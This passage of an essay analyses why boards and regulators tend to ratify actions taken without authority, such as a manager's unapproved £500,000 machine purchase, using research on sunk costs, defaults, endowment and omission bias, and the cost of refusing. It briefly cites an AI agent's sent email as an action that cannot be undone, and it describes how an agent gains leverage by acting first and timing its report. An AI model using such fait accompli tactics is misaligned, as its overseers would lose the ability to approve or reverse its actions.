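The inaction effect could work against approval of a completed purchase. If the machine stays unless the board objects, sending it back is the action, and disappointed directors may be drawn to it. If the agenda instead asks them to "approve the purchase", signing can feel like dealing with the problem. The chairman might shift a few votes by choosing which motion to put.

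### Is it ever reasonable to honour them?

Johannes Müller-Trede, who teaches decision-making at IESE Business School, and two colleagues argue that sticking with past spending can be reasonable. The school's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) summarizes their case. People often have incomplete preferences, meaning that they can't rank their options, so they have to choose somewhat arbitrarily. Staying with that choice afterwards is reasonable because it keeps their decisions consistent and spares them endless changes of course.

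Suppose the manager had chosen between two machines at the same price, one faster and the other easier to repair, and the directors couldn't decide which they preferred. They should let his choice stand, because they would gain nothing by swapping it for the other machine and then perhaps swapping back next year. That reason depends on a choice having been made, not on the amount spent, and it would be just as good if the machine had been a gift.

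The argument doesn't apply to the board that can return a £420,000 machine for £450,000. Those directors can rank their options, and they didn't make the choice they are supposed to be consistent with. Their own standing decision was that the manager shouldn't sign for more than £100,000 without asking. If stability is worth having, it is at least as good a reason to uphold that decision as to uphold his purchase.

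The examples in the IESE article also make perseverance look slightly better than they should. In one, an editor kept buying John le Carré's novels after two had sold modestly, and the third, *The Spy Who Came In from the Cold*, was a bestseller. An editor who thinks a writer is improving has a reason to buy the third book, whatever the first two cost. Readers also don't hear about the writers whose third books failed.

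### Keeping what is already bought

In most of these experiments, people decide whether to continue something, whereas a board asked for approval afterward decides whether to keep something, often with the option of recovering some of the money. Two pieces of evidence are closer to the board's situation.

Another of Arkes and Blumer's stories is about the owner of a printing company. A bankrupt competitor offers a computerised press for $10,000 that runs 50% faster than the owner's press at half the cost. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy it. When the $200,000 had gone on a new press, only 43 of 81 did, although the percentage improvement was the same. Many of those who refused wrote that they already had a good, expensive press. The earlier purchase was complete, and people passed up a bargain that would have made it look like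 a waste. A director could resist returning the machine for much the same reason. However, the owner in the story had bought the press personally and couldn't sell it.

The other comes from real companies. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines takeovers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. A company that promises 10 million shares worth $50 each expects to pay $500 million. If a general rise in the stock market lifts the shares to $55 before the deal closes, the company pays $550 million. The rise is luck and has little bearing on whether the acquired business is worth keeping. Yet buyers were 8% to 9% less likely to sell the business later when market movements had pushed the cost from the lower quartile to the upper one. If 20 buyers in 100 would otherwise have sold, a little over 18 did.

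This is the best evidence that sunk costs help completed deals survive, though the effect is modest. Guenzel found it concentrated in the years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in charge, which suggests that an approver with no part in the original decision would feel it much less than the participants in Olivola's cake study did. I would give the takeover evidence more weight than the cake study, but a new chief executive may be glad to sell a predecessor's bad purchase, and a board judging its own manager doesn't have that incentive. The effect is probably weakest for a principal who had no idea the purchase was coming, and strongest for one who had hinted beforehand that the factory could use a new machine.

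## Does a completed action become the new default?

The manager has changed the default, which is the outcome people get unless somebody acts to change it, by buying the machine. If the directors had done nothing in March, the company would have had no machine, but if they do nothing in June, it keeps the one it has. A director who is busy, undecided or unwilling to quarrel can therefore help to block the purchase in March and help it to stand in June without changing his mind.

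Three biases lead people to favour the default. They tend to prefer the present state of affairs because it is the present one (status quo bias). They give more weight to what they would lose from a change than to what they would gain (loss aversion). And they judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing (omission bias). All three favoured refusing the purchase in March, but they favour keeping it in June because it has become the default.

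They matter most when the seller offers £450,000, because the board should then send the machine back and these habits favour keeping it.

### Boxes already ticked

Much of the research on defaults is about forms. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites an experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate their organs when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Compared with having to choose, a default of donating hardly changed the rate, but a default of not donating cut it almost in half. The default had its large effect when it went against what most people would have picked if made to choose. The troubling case for a board is similar, because the completed action is one it would have refused in advance.

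*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If two options are otherwise equally popular, this means about 63% of people choose an option when it is the default and 37% choose it when the other one is. The results varied a lot, and some studies found no significant effect. Defaults worked better when people saw them as what they already had, or as a recommendation. A machine on the factory floor is something the company already has, and the manager's decision to buy it may look like a recommendation.

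The true average is probably lower than 0.68, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that work. White notes that recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected a large collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes in how people see their options, and the average effect almost disappeared. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive. Defaults probably still have some effect, given how large some of the measured effects are, but 0.68 is not a reliable estimate for boardroom decisions.

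A form also differs from a board meeting because people can accept a pre-ticked box without noticing it, whereas directors who vote on a purchase at least know that they are voting. The two cases are more alike when the purchase is listed near the end of long board papers as an item "to note", because directors can then miss it too.

### The option already in place

The classic experiments on status quo bias asked people to make an explicit choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students. One question asked them to imagine they had inherited a large sum and had to choose an investment. Some read that the inheritance was cash, while others read that much of it was already in one of the investments and could be moved with almost no tax or commission. Both versions offered the same investments.

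Across all the questions, people generally chose an option most often when it was already in place and least often when something else was. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to the results. If a share N of people would choose an option when nothing is in place, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it once it is the status quo. An option that would have split the vote evenly wins by 59% to 41%. One with 20% support rises to about 34%, but one with 80% support only to about 83%. Unpopular options therefore gain the most from being in place, partly because popular ones have less room to rise. This means a manager gains more by acting first on an unpopular proposal than on a popular one.

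The amount spent can become a default, as can the purchase itself. In another question, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. The difference between their allocations was about a quarter of the difference between the earlier ones, even though they had plenty of other figures to go on. Similarly, directors who would have budgeted £300,000 for a machine might think £400,000 modest after seeing an invoice for £500,000.

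Samuelson and Zeckhauser also asked students to act as the head of a consulting firm considering a move between an older building and a newer, better located one. The new landlord would pay all moving costs. Students whose firm was already in the newer building wanted their rent cut by 22% on average before they would leave. Students whose firm was in the older building would pay only about 10% more, measured on the same base, to move into the newer one. The newer building was worth about twice as much to students who imagined they were already there.

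These results have mostly held up. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They calculated that the original study was too small to give reliable estimates for single options. They found the bias again in the investment question and in questions about a safety budget and a choice of college jobs. In the budget question, the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.5 times as high when it was already in place as when another option was.

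The exception was a question about the colour of a new car. A dealer calls to say that a car is available in red, for example, and the buyer can accept it or ask for another colour. Students in the 1988 study had shown a clear bias on this question, but Xiao and colleagues found little or none. They suggest that this is because people know which colours they like, changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer, the red car has been on offer for only two days, and the buyer never chose red.

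The last two reasons are encouraging for boards, which didn't choose the machine either and may hear about it within days. The first two are less encouraging, because few directors have firm views about machine tools and returning one takes more than a phone call. Xiao and colleagues couldn't test which reason was correct.

### Mugs, chocolate and towels

The students in these experiments only imagined owning something. Experiments that give people an object before asking whether they want it are the closest laboratory match to the manager's purchase. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 Canadian students a coffee mug and, after a short questionnaire, offered to swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. To trade, they only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. Another 87 students got the chocolate first and could swap it for a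 mug. A third group of 55 started with neither and chose between the two.

| What students had first | Share ending with the mug | Share ending with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 56% | 44% |

Knetsch handed out the goods without asking what anyone liked, so about half the students in the first two groups should have wanted to trade, but only about one in ten did.

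In a second test, he used money, which is closer to the board's choice between a machine and a refund. Students who already had two chocolate bars wanted $1.83 on average to give one up. Students who had received two dollars instead valued a bar at $0.90.

The usual explanation is loss aversion. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, attribute both the reluctance to trade and the preference for the status quo to it. Someone offered chocolate for their mug gives more weight to losing the mug than to gaining the chocolate. Suppose a director values the machine at £420,000 throughout but counts every loss double. In March, paying for the machine is the loss, so he won't spend more than £210,000. In June, giving it up is the loss, so he won't return it for less than £840,000.

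Real directors are surely not that extreme. A company wants a machine for the money it earns, and people who trade for a living seem to part with things more easily. But even Indian investors with plenty of experience were reluctant to sell shares they had won in a lottery.

Outside the classroom the effect is smaller but still clear. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, used a yearly survey that gives German households a small gift for taking part. Interviewers gave each household either a towel or a notebook with a pen, chosen at random and worth about €5, and offered a swap at the end. Of about 2,800 households, 32% swapped, though random assignment should have left half of them with the gift they liked less. If everyone who swapped preferred the other gift, roughly a third of the people who had received the one they liked less kept it. Many of them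 probably didn't much care which they had, since both gifts are useful but ordinary.

Fehr and Kübler told half the households at the start that they would be able to swap later, but this made no difference. People apparently get used to having a thing immediately, even when they know they can give it back. This suggests that a board would not protect itself by announcing that every unapproved purchase is provisional.

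They also found that people who disliked losses in hypothetical bets were no less willing to swap. This casts some doubt on loss aversion as the cause, although people may treat a loss in a bet differently from the loss of a towel. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found the bias even in questions that were hard to interpret as gains and losses. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) considers another explanation, that people stay where they are unless they have a clear reason to move. The difference hardly matters for the board, which keeps the machine under either explanation.

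### Switching costs and good reasons

People who keep things as they are may not be biased. Changing an existing arrangement usually takes money or effort, and whoever chose it may have had a good reason. Either is a sensible ground for keeping it.

It is hard to tell sensible people from biased ones in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's data from Harvard University. In 1986, only 10% of newly enrolled employees chose the traditional Blue Cross health plan, but 31% of longer-standing members were in it. The gap appeared in every age group, and only 3% to 4% of employees switched plans in a normal year. This pattern is consistent with strong status quo bias, but employees also had a good reason to stay, because a new plan could mean a new doctor. When Blue Cross offered a cheaper version that let people keep their doctors, 466 of its members moved to it in a single year, which they would not have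 done if inertia alone had been holding them in place.

The questionnaires are better evidence of the bias, because several of them explicitly ruled out switching costs and people still showed it. People may have assumed there were costs anyway, which would explain why the bias almost disappeared in the question about the car. Some students may also have assumed that an existing safety budget was there for a reason. Xiao and colleagues found their strongest effect in the safety budget question, where the status quo was an official decision that many people had presumably checked.

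The results with mugs and towels are the best answer to both objections. Swapping took no effort, and nobody could think an experimenter had picked a mug for a particular student because it suited him. People still kept what they had. So part of the effect is a real bias, even if real cases usually involve something more reasonable as well.

A board that keeps the machine because "he must have had his reasons" has a weaker argument than it may think. If the manager's opinion is good evidence, it was equally good in March, when he could have put it in a proposal. His failure to ask is also evidence against the purchase, since a manager who expects forgiveness has most reason to skip asking when the purchase is doubtful. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that people may reasonably stick with an old decision to save the effort of analysing it again, but that reasoning doesn't apply here because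 the directors never analysed the purchase in the first place.

The board could ask whether it would buy this machine if the company had £450,000 in the bank and no machine. The choice is the same, but with nothing already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser wondered whether retirement savers would be less biased if their annual statements compared several ways of dividing their money without marking the current one. A board paper could do something similar. They also warn that knowing about the bias offers no obvious way to avoid it. Their own students readily accepted that other people had the bias but doubted that they had it themselves.

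### Doing harm and letting it happen

To return the machine, the directors would have to pass a resolution and arrange transport, and the accounts would record a £50,000 loss that followed from their vote. Keeping it loses £80,000 but requires no action, and the blame seems to belong to the manager.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, told people about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in one of the salad dressings at dinner. In one version he recommends that dressing, and in another he watches the opponent order it and says nothing. Many people thought the recommendation was worse, although his intention and the outcome were the same in both versions. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2020 and found the same pattern.

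Omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, because doing nothing usually keeps things as they are. Ritov and Baron (1992) separated the two with stories in which things would change unless somebody acted to prevent the change. People still reacted more strongly to a bad result of acting than to the same result of doing nothing. Xiao and colleagues cite other research in which the two biases operated independently. Once a machine has been bought, both biases favour keeping it.

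If the seller were going to collect the machine on 30 June unless the board confirmed the order, having the machine would still be the status quo, but doing nothing would send it back. A cautious company might prefer to buy on such terms if it could get them.

Even without that clause, omission bias doesn't always lead the board to keep the machine. A motion "to approve the purchase" makes approval look like an act, and a director may not want his name on it. The inaction effect, the urge to do something after bad news, can also outweigh omission bias. The bias is likely to be strongest when the board can leave the purchase in place without a vote.

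### Warming to what has happened

Besides finding the machine harder to send back, the directors may change their opinion and start to like it. *The Existence Bias* (Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall, 2009) reports a series of experiments in which people treated something's existence as a sign that it was good. Participants rated an arrangement more favourably when they believed it was the current one, and found a shape more attractive when they heard that it was common.

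In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin tried to find when this happens by surveying people just before and just after three changes that everyone knew were coming. San Francisco restricted the sale of plastic water bottles, Ontario banned smoking in certain places, and Donald Trump became president. People rationalised each change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before, by playing up its benefits or playing down its drawbacks for them. One of the three studies was preregistered, meaning that Laurin committed to its method in advance.

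Comparing Americans' views of the president before and after his inauguration is much like comparing the board's views in March and June. Americans learned almost nothing new about him from the inauguration, yet some of them thought better of him afterward. A director who finds in June that the machine "looks rather good, actually" may have learned something from seeing it run, or he may like it better simply because it now exists.

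Laurin's respondents couldn't reverse any of the changes, however, while a board often can, and that may matter a good deal. In earlier experiments, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit. People who thought it was certain to come tended to talk themselves into it, while those who thought it might still fail resented it more than they otherwise would have. If directors behave in the same way, they will come to like a machine that they can't return and resent one that they can. Liking it would do little harm to the decision in June, since a board should usually keep a machine that it can't return, but it would do harm later, when the directors remember a £500,000 mistake as quite a good buy and the manager asks for a higher spending limit.

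### Lucky and unlucky managers

By June, the directors may also know how the purchase turned out. The machine in the earlier example was equally likely to be worth £300,000 or £640,000, so at £500,000 it was a poor bet unless the company could get a good refund. The directors should use what they now know to decide whether to keep it.

Principals shouldn't use the outcome to judge whether a manager chose well, because he made the same bet whether it turned out well or badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that people do this anyway. In one of their cases, a surgeon offers a bypass operation to a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and probably add years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision to operate more highly when they read that the patient survived than when they read that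 he died. They knew everything the surgeon had known, and those who were asked said that results shouldn't count. A larger replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect, even among people who said this.

Baron and Hershey also found that people were more willing to let somebody decide on their behalf after a good result. This is the harmful part for a principal, since it amounts to giving a lucky agent more authority. The manager who made a bet that loses money on average is praised and perhaps given a higher limit if the machine turns out to be worth £640,000, but he may lose his job if it is worth £300,000.

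Outcome bias therefore works against an unlucky agent, sometimes unfairly, whereas the default always favors approval. It also interferes with the Treasury's rule that officials should approve late requests only if they would have agreed at the right time. Officials will easily believe that they would have refused a project they know failed, or approved one they know succeeded.

The two kinds of luck don't balance out, because agents can influence when their principals find out. The manager chooses when to write to the board. If the machine runs well in its first month, he can report it along with the production figures. If he has doubts, he can ask for approval on the day it arrives, when it is already bolted to the floor but nobody knows how well it will work.

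## What does refusing do to relationships?

If the board turns the manager down in March, it tells him that £500,000 is too much for this machine. He may be disappointed, but he can come back with a cheaper one, and nobody outside the company has to know. By June he has bought the machine, and the directors can't reject it without also telling him that he had no authority to buy it. Approval technically implies the same thing, because a board only needs to ratify what somebody did without authority, but it lets everyone stop talking about it.

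A refusal in June also lets down the seller, who thought he had a sale and may have turned away another buyer. Even if he agrees to take the machine back for £450,000, he has learned not to rely on this manager's signature, and he may well tell other people in the trade. The company is also harmed if its suppliers then start asking for deposits or for proof that the signer has authority.

The board shouldn't treat all of these harms alike. The manager's embarrassment costs the company nothing unless he resigns or works less well, and it might do some good if it makes him ask next time. The seller did nothing wrong, so decent directors may care about his loss even if they never expect to deal with him again. Damage to the company's reputation is an ordinary business cost and belongs in C, the relationship cost that must exceed £30,000 to justify keeping the machine when the seller offers £450,000.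 If the company spends £4 million a year with suppliers who respond by charging 1% more, it pays an extra £40,000 a year, so C exceeds £30,000 within the first year.

### Saying no to someone's face

People find it hard to refuse almost anyone who asks them directly. In *Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions* (Bohns, Roghaniziad and Xu, 2013), students asked strangers to write the word "pickle" in pen in what looked like a library book. The students explained only that they were playing a prank on someone who knew their handwriting. They expected to have to ask 10.7 people on average to get three to agree, but they had to ask only 4.7. Michigan Public's *For better or worse, asking for things is easier than you think* reports the result as percentages. The students expected 28% of people to agree, and 64% did. Some strangers called it vandalism, and others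 worried about getting into trouble or asked to use a pencil.

Only 23 students completed the task, and they could choose whom to approach, so 64% may be too high for people in general. But 20 of the 23 had underestimated how readily people would agree. In a similar experiment, 40 of 44 students underestimated how readily strangers would sign a form falsely stating that they had heard about a new course.

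Bohns and colleagues think that people who make a request don't notice how awkward it is to refuse. They tested this by asking 171 people to imagine situations such as sitting at a colleague's computer with her private messages open. People who imagined making the decision rated how comfortable they would feel doing the right thing at 5.65 out of 7 on average, but at only 4.75 if a companion urged them not to. People who imagined being the companion thought their urging would make hardly any difference.

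This awkwardness can't by itself explain why a board would approve in June what it would have refused in March, because a manager who brings a proposal in March is also making a direct request. It may help explain why he doesn't bring one. *It hurts to ask* (Bénabou, Jaroszewicz and Loewenstein, 2025) presents a model in which asking for help risks a painful refusal, since the other person can no longer plead ignorance of the need. If managers overestimate that risk as badly as the students did, some will act first to avoid a refusal they would never have received. They may then not realize how hard they have made it for the board to say no.

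### The fear of implying distrust

By June the directors also have to worry about what a refusal would imply. Psychologists who study advice call the fear that rejecting a recommendation will look like an accusation "insinuation anxiety". A patient could decline a doctor's suggestion to join a drug trial for any number of reasons. But if the doctor then mentions that he gets a fee for each patient he enrols, declining may suggest that the patient thinks the doctor is corrupt.

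*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on disclosures of this kind and finds that a disclosure can make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it. The paper attributes this pressure to people feeling obliged to satisfy the adviser's personal interests, a slightly different motive from the fear of giving offence.

Both motives may have influenced passengers in a field experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. An interviewer offered 253 passengers either $5 in cash for completing a survey or a lottery ticket worth $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8% took the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he also said he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% took it, although passengers trusted him less. Hearing about the bonus made only the women more likely to take the lottery.

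People who only imagined getting advice from a doctor with a conflict of interest worried about seeming to accuse him, but they were no more likely to follow his advice than people who weren't told about the conflict. In two of the three experiments, they were less likely to. Their loss of trust apparently outweighed the awkwardness, which may be easier to ignore when the doctor isn't in the room.

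The manager can put the directors in a similar position without mentioning a bonus. In March they could turn him down over the price or the timing. In June he has already staked his judgement on the machine, and a refusal can easily look like a verdict on his honesty. That is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments was judging a completed purchase. Directors who seriously distrust the manager may also refuse him however awkward it is, and the pressure is probably greatest on those who like him and have only mild doubts. (Whether people feel anything similar towards a piece of software is a separate matter.)

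### Admiration for people who persist

Directors may also worry, with some reason, about how a reversal will make them look. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) gave 429 Americans a story much like Arkes and Blumer's about the unfinished plane. Some read that the chief executive finished his inferior product anyway, and others that he cut his losses. Those who read that he finished it rated him higher for integrity and benevolence, by about 0.4 standard deviations each. They rated his ability higher by about half as much, which could have been chance. They also thought he was funnier, so part of the effect may be that they liked him more.

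In a second experiment, 602 people each received a little money and could pass some of it to a partner. The experimenters would triple whatever they sent, and the partner would decide how much to give back. Participants sent 60% of their money to partners who had supposedly chosen to finish the failing product and 47% to those who had supposedly abandoned it. A third experiment, with 1,589 people, suggested that people who chose to finish the product were in fact slightly more trustworthy. They planned to return 35% of what they received, compared with 31% for those who chose to stop.

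In a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020) found that people who went ahead after an earlier investment came across as more competent, warm and confident than people who didn't. When there had been no earlier investment, going ahead made people look worse. Similarly, a director who supports a bad purchase could lose respect if he does so before the money is spent but gain respect if he does so afterwards, even if the purchase is equally bad.

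So a board that stands by the deal may earn some trust, which is a benefit even though it comes from other people's mistaken admiration. It is hard to tell how large the benefit is, because the sums in these experiments were tiny and the players dealt with each other only once.

The chief executive in the story was also standing by his own decision, whereas directors who keep the machine are standing by somebody else's and giving up their own rule that the manager must ask before spending more than £100,000. Colleagues who know about the rule might respect them more for enforcing it. The seller, who doesn't know about it, sees only a company that bought a machine and then sent it back. A reversal therefore probably harms the board's reputation more outside the company than inside it.

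### Boards that rarely vote no

Boards seldom vote against management. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, read a year of minutes from each of eleven companies that the Israeli government wholly or partly owned, covering 402 board and committee meetings. Directors voted against management's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and partly against it in another 1.5%. On business matters, as opposed to things like pay and staffing, the combined rate was 1%. Management offered directors more than one option about 1% of the time.

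One case in the minutes comes close to a fait accompli. A company had lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive regularly told the board about his talks with several candidates, then picked one himself and informed the directors, who never voted on the choice. Two meetings later he asked them to approve the legal papers. By then, refusing would have meant reopening a decision they had already let pass.

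These figures don't prove that directors are timid, because the vote comes at the end of a longer process. The minutes show plenty of disagreement during discussions, but directors in the minority often then voted with everyone else. Boards asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed. On about another 8%, they took some initiative of their own, from changing a few details of a lease to writing a new policy on company cars. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against management. A vote can count as agreement even when directors rewrote the proposal before passing it. A chief executive may also sound directors out in private and drop an idea that would fail, which the minutes would not record.

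Boards can get rid of a chief executive just as quietly. Two of the four who left these companies had been pushed out, although their departures could have looked voluntary to the public. In one case, some directors had told the chief executive several times that he wasn't right for the job. He found a good position elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

This more innocent explanation is reassuring about ordinary proposals, but much less so about completed purchases. In June the board can't ask for a smaller machine or another quote. These boards seem to have exercised much of their influence by amending plans, and now the board can only refuse outright, which they hardly ever did. A board that keeps good control of management by arguing before the vote may therefore have very little control over anything it hears about only after it's done.

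The sample is small and unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who mostly earned between $185 and $350 per meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But they note that directors of large American companies had described a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive in earlier interviews.

### Whose cost is it?

Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, surveyed directors and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies. They found that directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over management met with what they call "social distancing" on their other boards. This happened mainly to directors of low or middling status. Directors who had recently experienced it, directly or indirectly, were less likely to take part in such changes afterward.

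Sending back one machine is a much smaller offence than changing how a company is run, so the punishment would presumably be milder. But the finding matters for C because the punishment falls on the director rather than the company. If he votes to keep the machine so that his friends on other boards will still talk to him, the company loses £30,000 for his benefit. He is unlikely to put it that way, even to himself, and may sincerely tell the meeting that refusing would be bad for relationships.

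The manager can exaggerate the cost too. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that each wanted large cuts in the chief executive's budget. One insisted on them. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget he had proposed. He may have meant it. But he was the person who stood to gain from the board's belief that a refusal would be a disaster, and he was also its main source of information on the point. (Company law has its own tests for votes taken under pressure.)

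Directors can check a claim that refusing would damage a relationship by asking how much it would cost to repair the damage. If keeping the machine would lose £30,000, and the seller would be content with an extra £10,000 for his trouble, the board should return the machine and pay him, which leaves it £20,000 better off. If the manager would resign, and replacing him would cost £60,000, the board should keep the machine unless it can find a cheaper way to keep him. A sensible principal counts that cost in full but gives no weight to a general feeling that the meeting would be unpleasant.

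Some of the unpleasantness is avoidable. In the Israeli companies, the chief executive couldn't legally be a director but sat in on virtually every meeting, so anyone who opposed him had to do it to his face. Bohns gives her students a day to think over a request and lets them answer by email, according to the NPR interview that Michigan Public carried. Directors could similarly discuss the machine without the manager and send him their decision in writing, basing their reasons on the price and the spending limit, not his character.

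A board that refuses a manager's purchase would still have to work with him afterwards. Bohns also surveyed nearly a thousand graduate students about unwanted romantic interest from colleagues. Those who had turned someone down often said they had avoided the person afterwards, and some had dropped out of shared projects. The people they had rejected tended to think saying no had been easy and had changed little. Refusing a purchase is less delicate, but a board that sends back the machine and then stops inviting the manager to meetings could damage the relationship in the way it had feared.

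## How hard is it to undo a completed deal?

Even a board that doesn't mind upsetting the manager has to work out how much money it would get back by undoing the deal. The recoverable value has so far been a single figure, but it is often what is left of a refund after the company pays several other bills.

Suppose the seller offers £400,000, because a used machine sells for less than a new one. The company pays £30,000 to have the machine dismantled and taken away. The manager has already hired an operator and promised a customer parts made on it, and settling with both costs £40,000. He also scrapped the old machine to make room, and a second-hand replacement costs £30,000. That leaves the board with £300,000.

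Any of these figures could be worse. A seller who has gone bankrupt may refund very little. The company may be unable to return what it received, particularly if it received somebody's work, which was one of the difficulties in the litigation over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. And some lost alternatives can't be replaced, such as a cheap lease that another supplier offered in March and later withdrew.

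Some effects cannot be reversed. Suppose the installers spilled solvent into a stream and killed the fish. A board that foresaw this in March would have counted it against the purchase. By June, returning the machine would recover the money but not the fish, so refusing gains the directors less than it would have in March. The same is true of a trade secret the manager has accidentally revealed, or an email that an AI agent has sent and a customer has read.

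Most of these costs grow with time. Used machines lose value, more customers place orders that depend on the new one, and other suppliers find other buyers. Suppose the company would get £450,000 back in June, after all costs, for a machine worth £420,000 to it. The chairman has a full agenda and puts the item off until December. By then the machine has less working life left and is worth £400,000, but a newer model has come out and the company would get back only £360,000. In June the board was £30,000 better off returning the machine, and in December it is £40,000 better off keeping it. Nobody has voted for the purchase, yet postponing the vote has settled the matter. (Delay doesn't always help the manager, since a machine that keeps breaking down may lose its value to the company faster than its resale price falls.)

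### Separating merged companies

Regulators and courts face the same choice as principals when they decide what to do about something a company has already done, and they have left better records of their decisions than most boards. They aren't principals themselves, because the companies that come before them are acting on their own behalf.

For much of the twentieth century, the American government often challenged mergers after the companies had combined. When it won, it needed relief, a court order that undid the merger's harm to competition. The obvious remedy was divestiture, which forced the merged company to sell what it had bought. Elzinga examined how well such relief had worked in his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), and published an article on the subject, *The Antimerger Law* (1969).

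Elzinga studied 39 cases in which the government had won or the companies had settled. He judged the relief by whether the business sold off was independent of its former owner and able to survive, and rated it successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. So the government got a reasonable result in about a quarter of the cases. When he also considered how long the relief had taken, he rated more than three-quarters of the cases unsuccessful.

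These ratings depend on Elzinga's own standards. A more forgiving judge might have rated some of the deficient cases higher, but the 21 failures would be harder to explain away. Relief in the 1970s seems to have been little better.

The obstacles he describes are much like the board's. The first was physically restoring a company that another had absorbed. If two merged dairies have closed a plant and combined their delivery rounds, a court can't hand the second dairy back, because it no longer exists. Somebody has to decide which plants, brands and staff would make up a working business, and then somebody has to buy it. The buyer with the most money and experience may be another large competitor, and selling to it would do little for competition.

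Officials often avoided these problems by leaving the merger in place and accepting restrictions on how the merged company did business. Elzinga thought these orders were ineffective and difficult or expensive to enforce. A board does something similar when it keeps the machine on condition that the manager promises to be careful with it.

He also saw that weak remedies would affect companies that hadn't merged yet. A company that expects to keep most of what it buys, even after losing in court, has little legal reason not to buy. He quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who said that the government "has won a lawsuit and lost a cause" if it wins in court without effective relief.

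Elzinga considered several reforms, including making companies notify the government before they merged. Congress required this for large mergers in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information. If the government objects, it can go to court while the two companies still have separate plants, staff and customers. Blocking the deal may waste legal fees and disappoint shareholders, but nobody has to rebuild a business that has already been absorbed. Because the government now makes its decision before a large merger closes, it seldom needs to break one up afterward.

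The government can still sue over a merger after letting it through. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that review mergers, allowed both purchases and then sued in 2020, arguing that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying its rivals. In *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supports Meta in the case, calls this "regulator's remorse".

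The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026), Judge James Boasberg found that Meta had no monopoly because it competes with YouTube and TikTok. He therefore did not have to decide how to separate businesses that Meta had owned for more than a decade and had partly combined. The FTC appealed in January 2026, and in August supporters of both sides were still filing arguments with the appeal court.

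Much of the appeal is about which date the court should use to decide whether Meta had a monopoly. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports the FTC's argument that the judge should have used the date the agency sued, not the date of the trial. If the trial date counts, a company can gain from every year of litigation in which a new rival grows. But breaking up a company that no longer has a monopoly could cost a great deal and do little for its users.

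TikTok's growth is new information about the market, and an official who had foreseen it in 2012 might have worried less about Instagram. So if Meta keeps both companies because of that growth, fait accompli pressure isn't the explanation. The case does show that a regulator that waits may lose both its grounds for reversing a deal and the practical means to do it.

### Building first in India

Reviewing projects in advance helps a regulator only if developers wait for the review. Rules that India's government issued in 2006 require developers of large projects to get environmental clearance before they start building. Officials decide which effects the developer must study, the public can object, and experts then appraise the project. Many developers started without clearance. Until 2024 they risked up to five years in prison, but the fine was at most 100,000 rupees, a very small sum for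 a mine owner.

In March 2017 the government offered an amnesty that gave developers who had already broken the rule six months to apply for a late clearance. They could get one only after an assessment of the damage, which they had to repair, and they also had to pay compensation. The government told a court in Madras that it would offer the amnesty only once. But in July 2021 the environment ministry issued an office memorandum, a kind of internal instruction, that set up a similar procedure with no closing date. Mongabay-India cites a report that the ministry had given late clearance to more than 100 projects, including mines and factories, and had begun the process for at least 150 more.

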